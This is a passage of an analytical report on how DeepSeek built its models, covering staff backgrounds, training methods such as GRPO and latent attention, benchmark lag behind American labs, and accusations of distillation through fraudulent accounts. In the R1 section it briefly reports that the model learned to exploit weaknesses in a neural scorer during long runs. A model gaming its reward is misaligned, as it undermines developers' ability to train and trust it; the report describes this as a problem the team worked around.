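Microsoft's lab was the best place in China to learn AI research for much of the time that DeepSeek's older staff were studying, and it also influenced people who never worked there. College Towns looked up the academic advisers of DeepSeek's researchers and found several Microsoft scientists among them. One, Baining Guo, had a doctorate from Cornell and also taught at Tsinghua. Most of the university professors among the advisers had studied only in China, so researchers with an American connection often had it through Microsoft.

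DeepSeek could have got only some of the skills it needed from the lab. Wu and Guo would have learned there how to design an experiment, pre-train a network on a large amount of data, and tell a real improvement from a lucky run, but they could not have learned how to train a model as large as DeepSeek's. WavLM, a speech model that Wu worked on at Microsoft, has about 300 million weights in its larger version. DeepSeek's first big language model had 67 billion, more than 200 times as many. Training a model of that size brings its own stability and hardware problems, and the engineers from High-Flyer were probably more use in solving them than anyone from Microsoft.

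Other Chinese AI companies also had former Microsoft researchers, so their presence at DeepSeek can't explain why it did better. KrASIA reports that Jiang Daxin staffed Stepfun with former colleagues from Microsoft Research Asia, and that 01.AI's founders included people from Microsoft, Google Brain and ByteDance. On the whole, these companies had more corporate experience than DeepSeek and deliberately hired for it.

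Part of this route closed in early 2023, when the Microsoft lab stopped taking interns from eight Chinese universities over concerns about links with the Chinese military, Asia Times reports. The eight included the Harbin Institute of Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University, where some of DeepSeek's authors studied. Students there would now have to train elsewhere, and DeepSeek is one place that would take them.

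### Anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind?

None of these accounts names anyone at DeepSeek in 2023 or 2024 who had previously worked at one of the three frontier labs. This is only moderate evidence that there was no such person, because none of the accounts set out to look for one. College Towns examined degrees and found nothing on the education of a third of R1's core contributors. Asia Times traced links to Microsoft and Chinese institutions. CNBC mentioned Nvidia and Microsoft but did not say whether it had checked for other employers.

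A well-known researcher would have been hard to miss, however. *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'*, by Jiang of the South China Morning Post, drew on insiders, and College Towns and Asia Times looked up DeepSeek's authors by name. The author lists were short enough to check this way, since KrASIA puts the number of engineers credited on the V3 report at 139. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff would have been the most newsworthy person on the list. But these searches could have missed someone who had spent a summer at Google as a student and never mentioned it online.

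A watchlist limited to staff of the three frontier labs would probably have contained nobody at DeepSeek. If it had also covered Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, it might have led a government to watch another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, instead of DeepSeek.

Widening the list to include large corporate AI labs changes the answer, but how much depends on who counts as an alumnus. A list of former employees would have included at least one of R1's 18 core contributors, Wu. Including interns and joint doctoral students would have added Guo. Including everyone who had written a paper with the labs' researchers would have added Gou and Shao, for a total of four, but the list would then have covered a good part of the world's academic computer scientists. These counts are minimums, because most of the 18 have left only a partial record of where they worked.

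Tracking Wu and Guo would have been useful, since both did important work on R1. It is less clear what a government would have concluded about them at the time. Wu's move would have looked like one Microsoft researcher in Beijing taking a job at a small Chinese company, in a year when Stepfun and 01.AI were recruiting from the same lab. It also came five months after High-Flyer publicly announced that it would work on AGI.

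## How the team learned to train large models, January 2024 to January 2025

Career records show whom DeepSeek hired, but the company's papers are a better guide to how those people learned to train a large model. Five papers, published between January 2024 and January 2025, cover DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeekMath, V2, V3 and R1. They credit the methods the team borrowed and describe many of its experiments. Research papers mostly report what worked, so these probably make the process look smoother than it was, but they include more failures than one might expect.

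### DeepSeek LLM: a borrowed design

The network in DeepSeek's first large language model closely followed Llama, whose design Meta had published. When Yu pointed out in the 2024 interview that most Chinese companies copied Llama, Liang said this was reasonable for anyone who wanted a product quickly, according to ChinaTalk's translation.

A team that has a published design must still work out how to run the training, and two settings matter a great deal. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before the algorithm adjusts the weights, and the learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves them. If the learning rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing power. The best values change with the size of the run, and nobody can afford to test several values at full size.

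DeepSeek's researchers tested them on small runs and extrapolated. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that its authors have kept updating, summarises the work. The team used eight computing budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and tried ten combinations of model size and data at each. It then fitted two formulas, in which C is the number of operations in the run:

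best batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271

best learning rate = 0.3118 × C^−0.1250

The batch size is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With ten times as much computation, the best batch size slightly more than doubles and the best learning rate falls by a quarter.

The full-size model had 67 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 8 × 10²³ operations. For a run of that size, the formulas give a batch of about 19 million tokens and a learning rate of 0.00032. But the run was about 2,700 times larger than the biggest trial, so the team was relying on its formulas far beyond the range of its data.

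Researchers at OpenAI had already published a rule linking the learning rate to model size in 2020, and *Predictable Scale* (2025) counts DeepSeek's formulas among several that followed. In that paper's experiments, the best batch size depended mainly on the amount of data, and the best learning rate on both data and model size, whereas DeepSeek's formulas use only the total amount of computation. The formulas worked for DeepSeek's own models but were not a general law.

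### DeepSeekMath: web pages and a new training method

The next paper, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), came out in February 2024. It describes a small model for mathematics, with 7 billion weights. The three core authors who did the work as interns came from Tsinghua and Peking universities. They started from a DeepSeek model already trained on program code and used HAI-LLM, High-Flyer's own training software.

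The team's first problem was finding enough mathematical text. They trained a simple classifier to tell 500,000 pages from a public collection of mathematical web pages from 500,000 ordinary ones. They ran it over 40 billion pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and kept the highest-scoring ones. Then they looked for websites where the classifier had picked out more than a tenth of the pages, and marked the mathematical parts of those sites by hand. They added the missed pages to the examples and trained the classifier again. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens. They stopped because the third round had already found nearly 98 per cent of these pages.

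Anyone could have used these tools. To test the quality of the text it had collected, the team trained a model with 1.3 billion weights separately on its own collection and on each of three public ones, using 150 billion tokens each time. On a set of school word problems, the model trained on DeepSeek's collection scored 23.8 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best public collection. The model trained mostly on scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv scored 2.7 per cent, slightly worse than with no mathematical training at all.

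That last result was surprising because developers commonly included such papers in mathematical training data. The team repeated the test with a second collection of papers and a larger model, and again found no clear benefit. Shao and colleagues warn that the papers might help larger models or be useful in combination with other text, and papers still made up 10 per cent of the data for the final model.

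They also tested the popular belief that training on code improves reasoning. A small model trained on code before mathematics scored 21.9 per cent on the word problems, compared with 19.1 per cent for one trained on general text first. A model trained on code and mathematics in a single stage scored lower, at 17.6 per cent. DeepSeek's interns trained several models to learn the sort of thing that a new employee at an established lab could learn by asking a colleague.

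The paper's most influential contribution was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method of training with rewards. It modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Raw scores are not much use in this kind of training, because a correct answer to an easy question should count for less than a correct answer to a hard one. The algorithm therefore also needs an estimate of how well the model was likely to do on each question.

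PPO gets that expectation from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, which learns to predict the score. This takes up a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when the score arrives only at the end of a long answer. GRPO drops the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

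Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. Aᵢ, the "advantage", is how much better or worse than average the answer was, relative to that spread.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are then:

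- first answer: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1
- second answer: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1
- third answer: −1
- fourth answer: +1

The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the first and fourth answers more likely and the second and third less likely. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each wrong answer's −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

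Two safeguards keep the adjustments from going too far. The algorithm tries to maximise the average, over the group, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − βD

where ρᵢ is the probability of the answer under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The "clip" removes the incentive to push ρᵢ beyond a limit set by ε. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. PPO already contained versions of both safeguards.

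GRPO raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 52.9. DeepSeek's later paper on R1 reports that Junxiao Song proposed the method and wrote the first version, and that Runxin Xu and Peiyi Wang, one of the interns, refined it.

### V2: one researcher's idea

By the spring of 2024, DeepSeek was moving away from Llama's design. Liang told Yu that he considered that design about two generations behind the international frontier in training efficiency and running costs, and that a company short of chips needed something better. V2, released that May, changed two parts of the network.

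One was attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text when it produces the next token. A layer of the network has many attention "heads", which process the text in parallel and pick up different information from it. For every earlier token, each head needs a "key", a list of numbers used to calculate how relevant that token is, and a "value", a list holding the information to pass on. The model keeps these lists in memory so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token.

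In standard attention with 128 heads, each head stores two lists of 128 numbers per token, for a total of 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. At V3's size, a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 400 gigabytes, the entire memory of five top-end chips.

Other researchers had already found ways to save memory. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) credit earlier methods that let several attention heads share keys and values, discard distant text, or store each number less precisely. Sharing and discarding also lose information.

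DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention, compresses the lists instead. For each token:

1. A matrix (a grid of learned weights) turns the token's internal representation into a short list of 512 numbers, which the model stores.
2. Another matrix produces a separate key of 64 numbers, which records the token's position in the text and which all the heads share. The model stores this too.
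3. When a head needs its own key and value, further matrices reconstruct them from the 512 numbers.

That makes 512 + 64 = 576 stored numbers per layer instead of 32,768, a reduction of 98.2 per cent. The compression matrices train with the rest of the network, so the network learns which information to keep. These sizes come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), since V3 inherited the design.

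The V2 paper gives a smaller saving, 93.3 per cent, because it compares V2 with DeepSeek's own 67-billion-weight model rather than with standard attention. The older model already shared keys and values among groups of heads, so it stored only 2,048 numbers per layer. V2 stores fewer numbers per layer and has 60 layers instead of 95, which together would save 82 per cent. It also stores each number in about 6 bits instead of 16, which raises the saving to 93.3 per cent.

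| Comparison | Memory per token without latent attention | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network with standard attention, one layer | 32,768 numbers | 576 numbers | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and V2, as run | 389 KB | 26 KB | 93.3% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and V3 | 516 KB | 70 KB | 86% |

The 98.2 per cent figure is right for explaining how the method works, but the comparison with Llama is a fairer way to judge how far ahead of its competitors DeepSeek was, because few developers of large models still used standard attention by 2024.

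This was the young researcher's proposal that DeepSeek had assigned a team to. According to Liang, the researcher, whom he did not name, had reviewed the main ways attention had developed and then simply thought of designing an alternative. The team took months to get it working. Another AI researcher told Yu that hardly anyone had successfully changed attention since its invention, let alone at scale, and that most companies would have stopped such a project at the planning stage for lack of confidence. Inexperience plausibly helped, but Liang's willingness to pay for months of uncertain work must have helped too.

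For V2, DeepSeek also changed the part of the network that processes each token after attention. In a "mixture of experts", this part consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Google researchers had developed the approach years earlier. DeepSeek used more and smaller experts and added some that process every token. V2 had 236 billion weights but used only 21 billion of them per token, and it could generate text at 5.76 times the rate of DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model.

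### V3: a large run without a restart

V3, from December 2024, kept both designs and nearly tripled the size to 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are in use for each token. It mainly shows how much better the team had become at running large training jobs. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, which has slower links between chips. In long runs, the error often shoots up suddenly, and engineers have to return to an earlier saved state. The V3 team reports that it never had to do this.

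The run also took relatively little computing time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU hours with the 30.84 million that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, and notes that some people have doubted DeepSeek's number. Zhao and colleagues put the training computation at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model, which uses all its weights for every token. Since the two models trained on similar amounts of text, this roughly tenfold gap in computation means the design of the network could explain most of the elevenfold difference in GPU hours, without any exceptional skill in handling chips.

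To keep the chips busy, the engineers arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which needs half the memory of the usual 16 bits. Others had proposed 8-bit training, but DeepSeek describes its own as the first test of the method on an extremely large model.

V3's developers also show how they decided what to put in the model. They considered an idea from Gloeckle and colleagues, who trained models to predict several future tokens at once instead of only the next one. DeepSeek's version predicts one extra token. The team tested it on a model with 16 billion weights and another with 229 billion, training each with and without the change. On a programming test, the change raised the small model's score by 6 points and the large model's by 9. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it raised the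 small model's score by 3.3 points but lowered the large model's by 0.9.

A team that had tested only the small model would have misjudged the change's effect. Scher cites similar results from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the field's most important innovations depends on the scale of training. The report describes four trials of the 229-billion-weight model. Based on computation per token, each took about 2 per cent of the computing used for V3's pre-training, or roughly 60,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 covers only the final run, not the earlier research and trials.

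### R1: learning from correct answers

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024. It said that o1 learned to reason through training with rewards, but did not explain how the training worked.

DeepSeek's team hypothesized that human examples might hinder a model's learning. Developers normally show a model many worked solutions before they start training it with rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that skipped this step. The team took V3 before any post-training, gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format, regardless of how it reasoned.

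The model produced 16 answers to each question, and GRPO compared them. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it rechecked its work more often. But the answers were unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the team added a few thousand readable examples at the start of training and further rounds of training afterwards.

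The paper names the people behind the main steps. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, the former Microsoft intern, jointly showed that rewarding a model only for the outcome leads it to produce long chains of reasoning. Song introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. Six other core contributors built the software that ran the training.

The paper also records several things that the team had to find out by trial:

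- When a neural network did the scoring, the model learned to exploit its weaknesses in long runs. The team avoided such scorers for reasoning problems and used simple checks, such as comparing a number with the known answer or running a program against test cases.
- The usual limit on how far an answer's probability can change at each update, ε, was too tight. Zhibin Gou proposed a much looser one, and in R1's first stage of reward-based training the team set it to 10, where common settings are well below 1. Too low a value made the model worse, and too high a value could make training unstable.
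- PPO did much worse than GRPO with one of its settings at 0.95, the default in most public software. When the researchers changed it to 1.0, PPO nearly caught up.

The PPO result is a good example of tacit know-how. Anyone could download PPO in 2024, but a newcomer who trusted the default setting would have concluded that the method was poor. The result also makes GRPO look less like a breakthrough than a convenient simplification that saved memory and a round of tuning.

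DeepSeek first tried the approach on a model with 30 billion weights, using A100s, the type of chip in High-Flyer's cluster. The results were promising, so it went ahead at full size. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 took about 80 more. At $2 per GPU hour, all of this cost $294,000, not counting the trials or V3.

### How little computing the ideas needed

The new methods DeepSeek used, both its own and those it borrowed, were often first developed with little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated that eight H100s had enough capacity to develop about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the figure Scher cites. Barnett listed 36 such innovations in pre-training, found the paper that introduced each one, and worked out how much computing its experiments had used. Measured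 by total operations, about half needed no more than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The transformer, the basic design of all these models, came out of experiments on single machines with eight much older chips.

This doesn't mean that eight H100s would have been enough to develop half of V3. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, which leave out failed attempts and often later work confirming that an idea holds at scale. The list also omits post-training and anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind kept to themselves. A quarter of the innovations were ways of spreading work over many chips, so they could need a lot of hardware even though they needed hardly any total computing.

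Eight H100s would be enough for some of DeepSeek's own experiments but not others. Training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 150 billion tokens, as the interns did to compare collections of mathematical text, would take the chips about four days at a normal level of efficiency. The model in one of the large trials for V3 would not fit in their memory, and even if it did, the trial would take about ten months.

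Barnett also found that the hardware used to develop a typical innovation had roughly doubled each year, and that if this continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A small team starting then might find it harder to do useful research on hidden hardware than these figures suggest, although Barnett adds that researchers short of chips would probably learn to use them more efficiently.

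### Was the know-how already public?

Such an inexperienced team may have managed all this because most of the know-how was public by 2023. Barnett's list supports this explanation, since DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations catalogued for V3. The true share may be even lower, because developers tend to cite their own work. The Llama design, PPO, the mixture of experts, the web archive and the text classifier were all available to anyone. If so, DeepSeek's staff needed chips and had to be good at reading papers and writing code, as top graduates usually are.

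Alternatively, the published papers may have left out the hardest parts, which DeepSeek then rebuilt through costly trial and error. Much of what the team reports fits this explanation better. The team could not have learned from any published source which learning rate suited its data, that the preprints would not help, or that its version of attention would work after several months of trying. The fourfold gap in computing that Liang guessed at in 2024 would also be hard to explain if everything important had been published.

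Later work suggests that publishing a setting doesn't make it easy to reuse. By August 2026, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) described tuning the batch size and learning rate together as standard, and cited DeepSeek for it. Yet in late 2026 the developers of *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), with several more years of literature to read than DeepSeek had, still needed their own experiments to choose a learning rate. They found just one public report with an explicit formula. After a rough correction for differences in method, it gave 0.00032, while their own trials gave 0.00051, about 60 per cent higher. The answer depended strongly on which text they used to measure the error.

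The two explanations are partly compatible, and the most likely account combines them. The ideas were largely public, but the settings, the judgement about which results to trust and the skill of keeping a large run going were not available in a usable form. DeepSeek got these by experiment, with some help from engineers who had run High-Flyer's cluster and researchers who had trained at Microsoft, and perhaps from text written by other companies' models. An experienced person from a frontier lab could probably have saved the team months, but no step in the papers clearly required one.

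The skill could still be concentrated in the frontier labs. DeepSeek's papers cover only methods that the team found in print or worked out itself, not those it failed to find. OpenAI may have had better methods in 2024 that nobody at DeepSeek thought of. But the papers do show that a team could get as far as V3 and R1 without such methods.

It is harder to tell how much of the work was expensive rediscovery, and three kinds of evidence would help. The most direct would be a record of all the computing DeepSeek used for research, including abandoned runs. If the trials for V3 used several times as much computing as the final run, the literature had left out a great deal, whereas a fraction as much would mean the team was mostly following known recipes. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers about this ratio, because published papers almost never give it.

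Another useful comparison would be with several new teams that had thousands of chips and the same papers but nobody who had trained a large model before. If most of them reached V3's level in about the same time, public knowledge would be enough. If most failed, DeepSeek either worked out something difficult that the papers left out or was lucky. The teams would have to use only papers published before 2024, because DeepSeek has since published its own results.

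The third test is how quickly researchers who leave DeepSeek can bring a new employer up to its level. If a few of them can do it much faster than equally able outsiders with the same papers and chips, then the know-how that matters is still in people's heads.

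## How close the models came to the frontier, and what they owed to American models

DeepSeek is a strong counterexample in the argument about tracking experts only if its models were nearly as good as the best American ones and its staff did most of the work themselves, rather than mainly copying answers from another company's models.

The usual measure of the gap is the lag between the day a publicly available American model first scored at least as high as the new model and the day the new model was released. The lag depends heavily on which tests go into the score, and it excludes models that a lab has built but not yet released.

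### R1 and o1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured its lag at 130 days, using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 exactly 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024.

In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 matched the finished o1 of December 2024, then about five weeks old, in mathematics and programming but not in general knowledge. According to the R1 paper, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, R1 scored 49.2 and o1 scored 48.9. R1 was somewhat weaker on difficult science questions (71.5 to 75.7) and much weaker on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (30.1 to 47.0).

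Both comparisons make DeepSeek look slightly closer to the frontier than it was because they use release dates. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, with much better results a month before R1 came out, but customers could not use it until the following April. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models.

The timing also helped. V3 had come out less than four weeks before R1, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 9.8 months behind the frontier, the widest gap it found for any leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). That figure is based on another of Artificial Analysis's indexes, on which V3 matched Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

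DeepSeek's gain of six months in four weeks came from a new method rather than a sudden improvement in its staff. OpenAI had just found this way to raise scores, and applying it to a model that was already good took few resources. A follower can catch up quickly in that situation, and may then fall back as the leader develops the method further.

### V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek spent most of 2025 updating V3 and R1. In its December release note for V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) said the model performed at the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, so by its own account it was about four months behind. It also claimed gold-medal results in the year's main international mathematics and programming olympiads for a variant that reasons at greater length. A program can check answers in those subjects during training, and R1 had been strongest in them too, so the medals are weak evidence of how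 well V3.2 did at anything else.

That year, however, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. The evaluation covered models released before V3.2. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce.

V4 followed on 24 April 2026, as a preview. Its larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as V3. Estimates of its lag range from about two months to eight:

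- *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives 2.2 months, the smallest gap it recorded.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, puts the model slightly below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier.
- CAISI (2026) estimates 8 months and considers V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5.

CAISI's estimate comes from a method designed for school examinations. The method gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

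p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent, and it rises towards 100 as capability pulls ahead. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then put the capabilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was new at the time, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

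The individual results show where the gap was:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
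| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the first two tests and was 14 to 17 points behind on the last three. The questions in the first three tests are public, so they can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model for that type of question. DeepSeek had little or no chance to do this with PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, or with ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set.

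CAISI is an American government body assessing a Chinese rival, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Its decision to weight five subjects equally is more debatable. In V4's evaluation, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so two of V4's three worst tests probably made up about two-fifths of its result. A different weighting would shorten the estimated lag, but it would be hard to get it down to two months without leaving out the private tests. For unfamiliar work, 8 months is probably the better guide.

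### December 2026

DeepSeek (2026) announced its next model, the smaller V4.1-Flash, on 10 September. It has 552 billion weights and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The company ranked it above V4 Pro, began to phase out the larger model and said that a V4.1-Pro would follow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) carried a post in which Artificial Analysis agreed that the smaller model had overtaken the larger one, at about a quarter of the price per token.

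Overtaking V4 Pro did not by itself put V4.1-Flash at the frontier. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests suggested good value for money more than a clear lead in ability. DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October, and Osawa described the new version in *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* as a significant improvement that came closer to the frontier. The company's next release, in November, was a set of services for app developers.

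By then another Chinese company had passed DeepSeek. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing. It scored 337 on the index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American model scored 368. DeepSeek's best model scored lower than Kimi's, so it was at least three months behind.

It is uncertain how far Chinese models trail the frontier. Epoch AI put the average lag of the leading open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the lag of Chinese models at up to nine months and blamed export controls, difficulties with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

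Liang himself has given a larger gap than most of the testers. Phoenix Technology's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of the transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors, reports that he put the gap with the United States at 12 to 18 months and was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives the gap from the same remarks as six to 18 months. The Chinese outlet Huxiu, which published the full transcript, warns that speech-recognition software produced it and that the numbers may contain mistakes, and Liang was still raising money when he spoke.

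Liang told the investors that restraint was his core strategy. In the extracts published in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li Lei and Wen Menghua, 2026), he was talking about profits and about not trying to keep the benefits of AI for one company. According to Huxiu's summary, he also said that DeepSeek would make its models as large as its resources allowed. That sounds more like a company that is short of chips than one that is content to stay about six months behind the American labs, as some accounts describe it.

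### The accusations

American companies have a different explanation for how DeepSeek kept up. They accuse it of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The developer needs only an ordinary customer's access to the stronger model.

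The technique is common and often done openly. DeepSeek used R1 to produce training examples for several small models and published the results. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025, days after R1's release, that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. Neither company published the evidence at the time, so outsiders could not tell how much data was involved or what was done with it.

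DeepSeek's most detailed reply came that September, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. In exchanges with the journal's reviewers, the team denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplementary material, the team said the text used to pre-train V3 came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but the team said it had not deliberately added any such text.

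The denial covers R1's reasoning and V3's pre-training, but not everything DeepSeek has trained since. The part about R1 is plausible because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and showed users only a summary and the final answer, so there was little to copy. The first version of R1 also learned without any worked examples.

The team also used rewards alone to train a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Alibaba had released the model before o1 existed, when the web could not yet have contained text from reasoning models. After the training, it scored 22.3 per cent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's finished version. Reward-based training evidently works without a reasoning model to copy from, but the result is for a small model and does not rule out that DeepSeek had other help with R1.

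The accusations became more specific in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, about 1 per cent of the total, compared with more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Commentators have sometimes attributed the whole total to DeepSeek, including one contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

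Anthropic also said that in some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the steps that might have led to a finished answer, which would supply the reasoning that companies hide. In others, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. It also asked for ways to answer politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept.

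A set of 150,000 exchanges is modest but could still be useful. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one of the later stages of R1's training, so if each exchange had yielded one good example, Claude could have supplied about a fifth of a similar set. Anthropic could count only the traffic on its own models that it detected and traced to DeepSeek, so its figure is a minimum for DeepSeek's use of American models as a whole. Because the figure dates from a year after R1, it is probably more relevant to V3.2 and V4.

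On 23 April 2026, the day before V4's release, the White House's science and technology office issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Contributors to the Council on Foreign Relations write that the memo was widely seen as aimed at DeepSeek and that the administration promised to look for ways to hold those responsible to account. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad. Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says the department's cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and objects that American officials have turned a neutral technical practice into a question of theft and security. The objection is fair about the technique itself, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

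### What distillation can transfer

DeepSeek has published some of the best evidence on how much distillation can do. In the R1 paper, the team tested two ways of improving an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Training it with rewards, as with R1-Zero, gave an AIME score of 47.0 per cent. Distillation, which meant training it on examples written with R1, gave 72.6 per cent, not far below R1 itself. Distillation also took much less computing power, because the small model did not have to discover good ways of reasoning by trial and error.

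During post-training, a weaker model can learn from a stronger one how to set out a problem, when to check its work and what a good answer looks like. It can also pick up some facts, and the stronger model's grades can replace those of expensive human experts.

Distillation depends on starting with a capable model. The Alibaba model and V3 had each been pre-trained on a vast amount of text, and queries to an American model could not realistically have replaced that pre-training. At a generous 2,000 tokens per exchange, collecting V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 7.4 billion exchanges, more than 400 times as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies together.

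A model's answers reveal almost nothing about how its developers built it. They do not show how the network stores its keys and values, how to divide the work among 2,048 chips, or which learning rate will keep a run stable. DeepSeek's staff therefore could not have found V2's compressed attention by asking ChatGPT questions.

DeepSeek has kept changing its designs. V4 uses a new form of attention that needs much less computation to process a context of a million tokens, and V4.1-Flash separates reading text from writing it. Chris McGuire, a Council on Foreign Relations contributor, is a severe critic of DeepSeek and wants tighter controls on chips, but he counts V4's attention among its "real engineering achievements". He also thinks Chinese labs have largely kept pace with American ones in getting more out of their computing power.

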